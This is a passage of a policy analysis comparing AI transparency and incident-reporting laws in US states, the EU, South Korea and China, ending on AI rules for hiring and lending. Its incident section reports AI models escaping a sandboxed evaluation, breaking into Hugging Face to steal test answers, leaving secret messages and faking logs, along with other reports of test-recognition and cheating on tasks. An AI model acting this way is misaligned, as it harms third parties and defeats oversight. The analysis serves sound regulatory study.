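A developer may use a new model internally for months, to write code or run experiments, before releasing it. If the model evaded the company's controls, it could do harm even if it were never released. The states address this risk through confidential summaries.

Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models, by default every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and notify the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, a developer needs the regulator's agreement to use another schedule. Illinois's law also mentions its agency's agreement, but the wording is unclear, and the agreement might apply only to updates.

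The word "any" leaves a gap, because a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. The framework partly closes this gap, since developers must describe in it how they assess internal use and then follow that description. But they decide how often to assess, and SB 53 gives an official who receives a thin summary no power to demand the full assessment.

All three states exempt internal-use summaries from public-records requests. New York's office may share them with other government bodies. The California and Illinois acts expressly allow officials to share incident reports but contain no similar permission for the summaries. Developers must also file incident reports with the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

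New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and owners, and three contacts for officials. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more, which most such companies don't have.

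This filing requires the developer to identify itself but contains no safety information. Both states will publish the names of companies that have filed, which should give the public its first official list of large frontier developers. A company that wrongly thinks it falls below the threshold won't appear on the list. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and that large developers must register by 1 January. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, part of the Department of Financial Services, is in charge, and the developers share its costs.

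The main differences between the acts are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework from 1 January 2028 |
| State recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general also receives incident reports |
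| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten matters | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | Same as California |
| Transparency report | Seven basic facts; large developers add four summaries | Same as California | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule, apparently with the agency's agreement |
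| Disclosure statement | None | At least every two years | At least every year |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Duties that federal rules could replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act, if the federal rules also require audits |

New York could expand its list without another vote in the legislature, because the state's office can make rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as information after a serious incident. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to legislators.

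Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three acts together amount to a national standard, since developers will offer the same models in every state. That seems right for the public documents. A company has little reason to write separate frameworks for California and New York, so it will probably write one that meets New York's wording.

### What the EU requires

The EU's duties also cover smaller models and developers. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk", and it adds safety and security duties for such models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that condition.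 Neither threshold depends on the developer's revenue.

| Document | Who must prepare it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Developers of general-purpose models | AI Office and national authorities | On request |
| Information for downstream companies | Developers of general-purpose models | Companies that build the model into their own systems | Available from release |
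| Summary of training content | Developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones | Everyone | At release, with later updates |
| Safety and Security Model Report | Signatories of the Code's safety chapter, for models with systemic risk | AI Office | Normally by release, with later updates |

Developers of free, open-source models don't owe the technical documentation or the downstream information unless the model poses systemic risk.

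The technical documentation covers much that American state laws leave out. Annex XI of the AI Act requires it to describe the model's architecture and number of parameters, its training methods and main design choices, the origin and selection of its data, and the computing power and energy used in training. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must add its evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. An official could use this documentation to check whether a model crossed the computing threshold, which a reader can't do with a Californian transparency report.

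Downstream companies get a shorter package, set out in Annex XII. From it, the vendor in the earlier example would learn what tasks the model is meant for, what formats and lengths of input it accepts, how to connect it to other software, and where its training data came from. The annex doesn't list evaluation results, but the vendor could argue that some are necessary because Article 53 requires enough information for it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Developers that sign the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice promise to answer requests for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

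Developers write the public summary of training content by filling in a template that the Commission published in July 2025. They give the approximate amount of text, images and other material, and describe each source: public datasets, licensed or private collections, material from websites, user data and synthetic data. For websites, they must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content they collected, with a lighter rule for small companies. They must also explain how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content. A newspaper can see from the list whether a developer collected a lot from its website, but not which articles the developer used.

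The Safety and Security Model Report is the closest European equivalent to an American transparency report, but it is much more demanding. The developer describes the model and its behaviour, the risks it identified, its tests and their results, and its protections against misuse and theft. It attaches any reports from outside evaluators and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use the examples to check whether responses recorded as refusals really were refusals.

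The developer must also argue in the report that the remaining risk is acceptable and say what foreseeable changes would undermine that argument. Under SB 53, a company can state that a model stayed below a threshold without defending the threshold. The European report lets readers criticize more of the reasoning, but usually the only reader is the AI Office, because signatories publish a summary only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

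A developer that doesn't sign the Code doesn't have to write a Model Report, but it must show in another way that it meets the AI Act's requirements. The more than 180 signatories mentioned in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) signed a separate voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content.

### What the AI Office can demand

For the first year of these duties, the AI Office could only work with developers informally. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to compel them to cooperate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that Article 91 lets the office require technical documentation, training-data summaries, model reports and other compliance materials. A developer that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine.

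The office can also look beyond the developer's own account. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it can obtain access to a model and evaluate it, require corrective measures, and in serious cases have the developer restrict or withdraw the model. None of the three American acts gives a state agency a comparable right to test a model.

The European Commission describes technical dialogues with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", but the office has also made formal requests for information. It sent the first ones on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who advises companies on EU rules. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them more complicated than the title suggests.

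Officials still have to know what to ask for, and complaints from customers may help them. The Commission has opened a channel through which downstream companies can complain that a developer's documentation is inadequate, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This gives companies that can't get clear information from a developer an option besides going to court.

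Developers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The AI Omnibus, the legislation that postponed the EU's high-risk rules, didn't delay enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

### Training data in California, and the rules in South Korea and China

California's AB 2013 applies to any generative AI system or service released since 1 January 2022 that Californians can use, with no computing or revenue threshold. The developer must post a training-data summary covering twelve points, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information. The developer must also state whether it bought or licensed the data, when it collected them, and whether it used synthetic data. A company that substantially modifies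 someone else's model counts as a developer too, so a vendor that fine-tunes a language model for a public chatbot has to post its own summary. Unlike the EU's template, AB 2013 doesn't require a list of the websites that supplied the most data.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and its implementing decree also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers of systems above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but the act doesn't require them to publish those results. Foreign companies above certain sizes must appoint a representative in South Korea who can submit the documents for them. The act also covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare and lending, where companies must tell users about the AI and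 keep records of their safety measures.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers a public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its area of use and a self-assessment report. Officials can also require the company to explain the source, size and type of its training data and how it labelled the data. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of registered services but not the assessments. The assessments also differ in purpose from the American laws, since much of the testing concerns political and other content that the Chinese state prohibits.

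### A system card compared with the SB 53 list

SB 53 lets developers put the contents of a transparency report in a system card, though the law may require only part of what a typical card contains. Anthropic published the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. No American law then required anything in the card, so it shows what one company chose to publish before the duty began. Anthropic's framework at the time was its Responsible Scaling Policy.

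| Part of the card | Closest item in SB 53 | Would SB 53 require it from a large developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of help with dangerous weapons and of autonomous AI research, under the Responsible Scaling Policy | Assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results | Yes, in summary |
| Decision to release the model under "AI Safety Level 3", a set of protections against theft and misuse | Other steps taken to follow the framework | Yes, in summary |
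| Work by outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Yes, for assessments under the framework |
| Tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour | Assessments of catastrophic risk | Only if the framework calls for them |
| Cybersecurity tests | Assessments of catastrophic risk | Only if the framework calls for them |
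| Tests of everyday safeguards, such as refusing harmful requests | None | No |
| Reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task | None | No |
| Possible welfare of the model itself | None | No |
| Description of training data | None | No, though AB 2013 now requires a summary |

A developer using such a card for compliance would also have to include the seven basic facts. Supported languages and a way to contact the developer are easy to forget in a document written for safety researchers.

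Some of the most useful material in the card isn't clearly required. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes said during tests that it seemed to be in one. A model that can recognise a test may behave better there than with customers, so the finding should lower confidence in the other results. SB 53 doesn't specifically require developers to report it, although omitting it could make a confident safety claim misleading.

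SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise in its transparency report only the assessments it carried out under its own framework. The law names losing control of a model as one of the catastrophic risks, and a model that deceives its developer is an obvious warning sign. But if the developer runs its deception tests as separate research, it can apparently leave them out of the report.

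## Which AI incidents must be reported, and how quickly?

California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. But the definition is narrow. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, California officials concluded that the law didn't require a report.

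### The four categories in the state laws

All three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. According to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal database, an event qualifies only if it fits one of four descriptions:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
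3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the fourth category covers events that haven't yet harmed anyone. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model but nobody was injured, these laws wouldn't require the developer to report it.

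### Deadlines and contents in the three states

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), a developer has 72 hours from deciding that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The 72 hours presumably start at whichever comes first, though the statute isn't explicit. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* also allows 72 hours, counted from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

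The starting point of a reporting deadline could matter as much as its length. A developer in California might investigate strange activity for a month and then argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended. That argument would be harder to make in New York or Illinois.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. But the rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and most of that definition requires an injury to have already happened. The rule may therefore not cover a model that is about to injure someone for the first time.

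The reports can be very short. Counsel Stack's text of California's reporting rules lists four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Illinois requires its reporting form to include a question about internal use, but doesn't list that item among the things a developer must send. None of the states expressly requires the developer to explain the cause or say what it has fixed. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

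Members of the public can file reports too. Officials must review the ones from developers and may review the others.

### The EU's two channels

The EU has one reporting channel for general-purpose models and another for high-risk AI systems. Both use the term "serious incident", which covers a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly causes at least one death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

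Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a developer whose model poses systemic risk must report any serious incident to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice turns this into fixed deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists, and sets a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still report, but has no fixed deadline.

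| Rule | Event | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
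| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |
| EU Article 73 | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread breach of EU law | 2 days | National market surveillance authority |
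| EU Article 73 | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days | Same |

Under the Code, the first report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the developer's response, and any action it recommends to officials. If the developer doesn't know something yet, it notes the gap. It then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns the developer found while monitoring the model, including data on near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but didn't). A near miss on its own doesn't require a report.

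The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal isn't sure this will hold in practice.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as the credit-screening product in the earlier example. If a European bank found that the software was illegally marking down applicants of one ethnic group, the bank would have to tell the vendor and the authorities. The vendor would have to file a report as soon as it established that its software was probably responsible, and within 15 days in any case. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lets the vendor send an incomplete report first. The vendor must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the software in a way that might hide the cause. Makers of AI medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

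The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September, with comments open until 7 November. It isn't clear whether a final version has followed. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest, so the reporting duty will have little practical effect before then.

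### China's rules and the OECD framework

China's closest equivalent is a set of general cybersecurity rules, in force since 1 November 2025. Most companies that operate networks must report a fairly serious incident to the provincial internet regulator within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. These deadlines are much shorter than the American ones, but the rules cover network attacks and failures. A Chinese company would have to report a break-in by an AI model, but a developer might not have to report that its own model had deceived it if nothing was disrupted.

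Because definitions vary, officials can't simply add one country's incidents to another's. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has tried to create common terms. It calls an event that leads to harm an "AI incident" and one that could plausibly do so an "AI hazard", and its voluntary reporting framework has 29 criteria for describing an event. The Commission wants its Article 73 guidance to align with the framework, which could eventually make reports from different countries comparable.

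American state laws differ greatly from this. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses "incident" for both harmful events and near misses, and found no agreed definition of the term as of July 2025.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible.

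OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. They were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and broke in to get them. Nobody had told them to do this. Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

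Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board that agents were using, and that 700 joined the attack.

The intrusion caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category of critical safety incident could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines that category's elements one at a time.

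Arnold and Llerena first consider whether the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The models got around restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide their actions. More evidence emerged in August. According to Mission Local's account of the outside investigation, agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Because a developer uses such logs for monitoring, faking them looks a lot like deception.

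The next element requires that the behavior occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The models were in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena think the element is arguably met, because the test wasn't designed to produce an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exception more broadly, so that it covers OpenAI's test. The statute's wording favours Arnold and Llerena's reading, because the words "designed to elicit this behavior" would be redundant if the exception covered any evaluation.

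Arnold and Llerena find the last element, a demonstrated material increase in catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking ability makes a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in a model's capabilities, and stealing test answers is far less harmful than causing 50 deaths. One can still reasonably argue that the event satisfies this element, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and this event involved both. The harm was not on the scale the definition describes, but an event can show that a risk has grown without causing that much harm.

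A court could probably decide this either way. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer shouldn't need to settle such questions before filing a one-paragraph report. Officials often can't know whether a model was deceptive, or whether risk has increased, until they have the information the report is supposed to provide.

### What officials in California and Brussels did

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Snow testified before the investigators published their findings about faked logs, so the office may have based its conclusion on incomplete information. The state's attorney general has opened an investigation,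 and OpenAI has called for a stronger SB 53.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the intrusion. His claim is plausible because SB 1047 would have required reports of models acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, without requiring proof of deception. But the bill covered only events that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed much the same point.

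OpenAI notified EU authorities of the incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

Other lawyers doubt that the Act applied, because its duties concern models placed on the EU market and one of the models here was an internal prototype. The Code's reporting commitments, however, apply throughout a model's life, including before release. *Bot Mutiny's EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story, describes the legal dispute and reports that the AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

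Two smaller cases suggest that companies and officials are still working out when to file reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a dormant website that OpenAI's agents took over in the spring and used to message one another. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't tell whether it came "without undue delay". In the second case, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but hadn't submitted a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

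### The limits on the outside investigation

OpenAI let outsiders investigate, although no law required it to. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to METR's scope statement, quoted by beSpacific (2026), they mostly examined what the models did between 7 and 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation.

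Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, even though it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. As a result, they could describe the models' behaviour in detail but couldn't judge whether the company had responded properly to warnings.

There was at least one clear warning before the Hugging Face incident, which The Decoder says began on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical report, describes an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board to help them move through the network, and decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

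### Anthropic's voluntary disclosures

At the end of July, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake let them reach the real internet. Anthropic still called the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

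Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, so the fourth category almost certainly didn't apply. A model can openly break into several companies without triggering a report, even though a model that does less damage but hides it might trigger one.

The public learned about OpenAI's role and Anthropic's incidents because the companies chose to disclose them, though they had some reason not to. Arnold and Llerena point out that a voluntary system brings more scrutiny to companies that disclose information than to those that don't. The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are an example. Officials should ask such questions, but a rival that didn't disclose an incident would have avoided them, and nobody can tell from a company's silence whether it had an incident.

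### Near misses and other proposed reforms

GovAI's brief recommends that laws cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. If the alert of 27 June had counted as a near miss, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report to officials by 30 June, nine days before the break-in began. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 12 July, three days after the break-in began.

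An early report might not have prevented anything. OpenAI's staff had seen the activity and judged that the test could continue, so they might not have recognised it as a near miss. A state official reading a short summary might have agreed with them. The case for reporting near misses depends partly on whether the recipient understands the report and can ask for more information.

The most obvious objection is that officials would receive too many reports and miss the important ones. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. If companies had to report every such attempt, they would file thousands of reports.

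Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring reports of events likely to change what officials believe about the risks: unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. The message board would qualify, but the fake screenshot probably wouldn't. Companies could combine minor events into periodic reports, and an agency could adjust the list as it learned which events were uninformative. The boundary would still be vague, but that matters less when a mistake means filing one unnecessary paragraph.

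Companies also worry that a report admitting to a missed warning could become evidence against them in a lawsuit. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes safe harbours that would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme. GovAI recommends testing such protections in a pilot. If the rule only stopped plaintiffs from using the report itself, victims could still sue over the break-in. Removing liability for the break-in too would give companies a strong incentive to report, but less reason to be careful.

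Another objection is that paperwork distracts people who are trying to contain an attack. This is a weak objection to the American laws, since someone could write a four-item report in half an hour. It is a stronger objection to the EU's longer reports, or to investigators who want access to engineers during an emergency. Arnold and Llerena would allow a simple notice at first, with the full account due after the company has dealt with the incident.

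A later account of an incident is useful only if the evidence survives. GovAI wants laws to specify which data developers must preserve. The SAFE proposal, a reporting framework for AI agents that TinyFish says is backed by more than 120 organisations, lists nine kinds of evidence, including prompts, agents' actions, their permissions and any human approvals. After the faked logs at OpenAI, it seems sensible to keep at least one copy of the evidence where the agents can't edit it. GovAI also recommends better ways to identify whose agent took an action. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but it took five days for the public to learn whose agent it was.

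GovAI and METR both want independent investigations of serious cases. According to The Decoder, METR's list of what investigators would need includes tools for searching the training data for similar incidents. In a more thorough investigation, they might retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. That could be slow and expensive, and it would expose some of a developer's most valuable secrets. It would make sense for an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, but not for most near misses.

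GovAI would also have officials check that developers fix the failures and that the lessons reach other companies. Some of those lessons could be shared without being published. The industry's own body argues in *Frontier Model Forum's Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* for getting timely, usable information to the people who can act on it.

### Aviation's confidential reporting system

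American aviation adopted confidential near-miss reporting after a crash that such a system might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks before, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

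The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports. As TinyFish describes, NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees a report, and gives the reporter proof of filing. A pilot who filed within ten days can use that proof to avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

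This design answers the self-incrimination objection quite well. If similar rules applied to AI, OpenAI could have reported the message board in June with some protection, but it would have had none for the break-in in July. NASA's analysts handle around 100,000 reports a year, which suggests that a system can manage a large volume of reports if there is funding for enough staff to read them.

Confidentiality would be harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of large frontier developers. Readers would easily identify the company behind an "anonymous" account of 700 agents attacking a well-known AI platform. It might work better to let individual engineers report, as individual pilots do, because there are thousands of them and each would be harder to identify.

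Lessons from near misses also transfer less easily between AI developers than between airlines. Many airlines flew into Washington, so the United crew's mistake mattered to all of them. An AI developer's near miss may depend on its particular model and network, although badly isolated tests have already caused problems at more than one company.

Researchers can't easily measure how many crashes the NASA system has prevented, because air travel became safer for many reasons. The system is also more useful for finding hazards than for counting them, because pilots choose what to report, so more reports of a problem don't prove that it is becoming more common.

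Aviation combines voluntary reporting with compulsory reporting. U.S. airlines must notify federal investigators immediately of an accident, and an independent board can investigate whether or not the airline cooperates. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends a similar mix of mandatory and voluntary reports for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses how the two kinds of reporting fit together. Aviation offers good support for combining them, but much less for relying on voluntary reports alone, which is roughly how the public learned of the incidents in the summer of 2026.

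### What the annual summaries will show

All three states exempt individual incident reports from public-records requests, so most readers will have to rely on annual summaries. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to *State of California's Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. In it, the Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and legislature "anonymized and aggregated" information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed.

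The summary may contain very little. If the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the threshold, the official incident total for 2026 could be zero. If there was only one incident, the office may struggle to describe it without identifying the company. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

New York's first summary is due on 1 January 2028, and Illinois's is due a year later. Both states must also recommend any changes their laws need and describe other relevant developments. Officials could therefore discuss an event like the Hugging Face intrusion even if no company had to report it, and that discussion might be more useful than the count.

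Companies may eventually be able to report incidents to a federal agency instead of to the states, if the states decide that a federal rule is at least as strict as their own. New York would still require copies of those reports, but California's SB 53 wouldn't, so California's summaries could omit incidents reported only to the federal agency.

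## What must be disclosed about AI used in hiring, lending and public services?

The laws that matter most to the loan applicant in the earlier example cover AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. They bind the bank as well as the vendor, and some entitle the applicant to an explanation. Most haven't taken effect yet. New York City's law on hiring tools has applied since July 2023, so much of the evidence on how such laws work comes from there.

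### The vendor's duties in the EU

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Before selling a credit-screening product in the EU, a vendor must write technical documentation covering the product's design, data, testing and arrangements for human oversight. The vendor must keep this documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities if they ask.

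The bank receives instructions for use that state the product's purpose, its accuracy, the conditions in which it may go wrong and how staff should supervise it. Where appropriate, they also state how well the product performs for particular groups of people.

The vendor must also register the product in an EU database. The public entry gives the product's purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, and a copy of the instructions. A journalist could therefore look up the product's claimed accuracy without asking the vendor or the bank. Products for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only officials can read.

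A vendor may decide that a product on the list isn't high-risk, perhaps because it only sorts application forms before a person reads them. The 2024 Act still requires the vendor to register such a product, which lets outsiders find the decision and challenge it. In 2025 the Commission proposed deleting that duty, but legislators appear to have kept it.

### The bank's duties in the EU

An employer must tell its workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace. A deployer that uses a listed system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is doing so. If a decision has a serious adverse effect on someone, that person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

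Some deployers must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders that score individuals' credit, and life and health insurers. The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system and how often, who could be harmed, who will supervise it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to write one, even though hiring is on the high-risk list.

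The deployer sends the results of its assessment to the national market surveillance authority. A public body must also register its use of the system and include a summary of the assessment, usually in the public part of the database. Residents can therefore usually read a summary of what a city's benefits office found when it assessed its software, but a bank's customers have no right to see the bank's findings.

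### What the Digital Omnibus changed

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before most of the duties were due to begin. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit-screening software, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

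The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies. That is a good reason to delay the technical documentation, since vendors were waiting for standards on how to test their products. It is a weaker reason to delay the notices, because a bank doesn't need a European standard to tell an applicant that software scored her.

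The Omnibus also changed some of the duties:

- Small and medium-sized companies, and "small mid-caps" just above them in size, get simpler documentation duties, as Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* notes.
- Developers and deployers must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI. Before, they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- Deployers of high-risk systems may, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. The 2024 text gave only developers of those systems that permission.
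- The Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements where product-safety laws already provide equal protection.

The third change could matter a lot to the applicant, because without data on ethnicity, a bank can hardly check whether the software turns down one ethnic group more often than another.

The Act generally covers systems that were on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

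For now, European applicants depend mainly on the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's Court of Justice has read this right fairly broadly, holding in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

### Three sets of American rules

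New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

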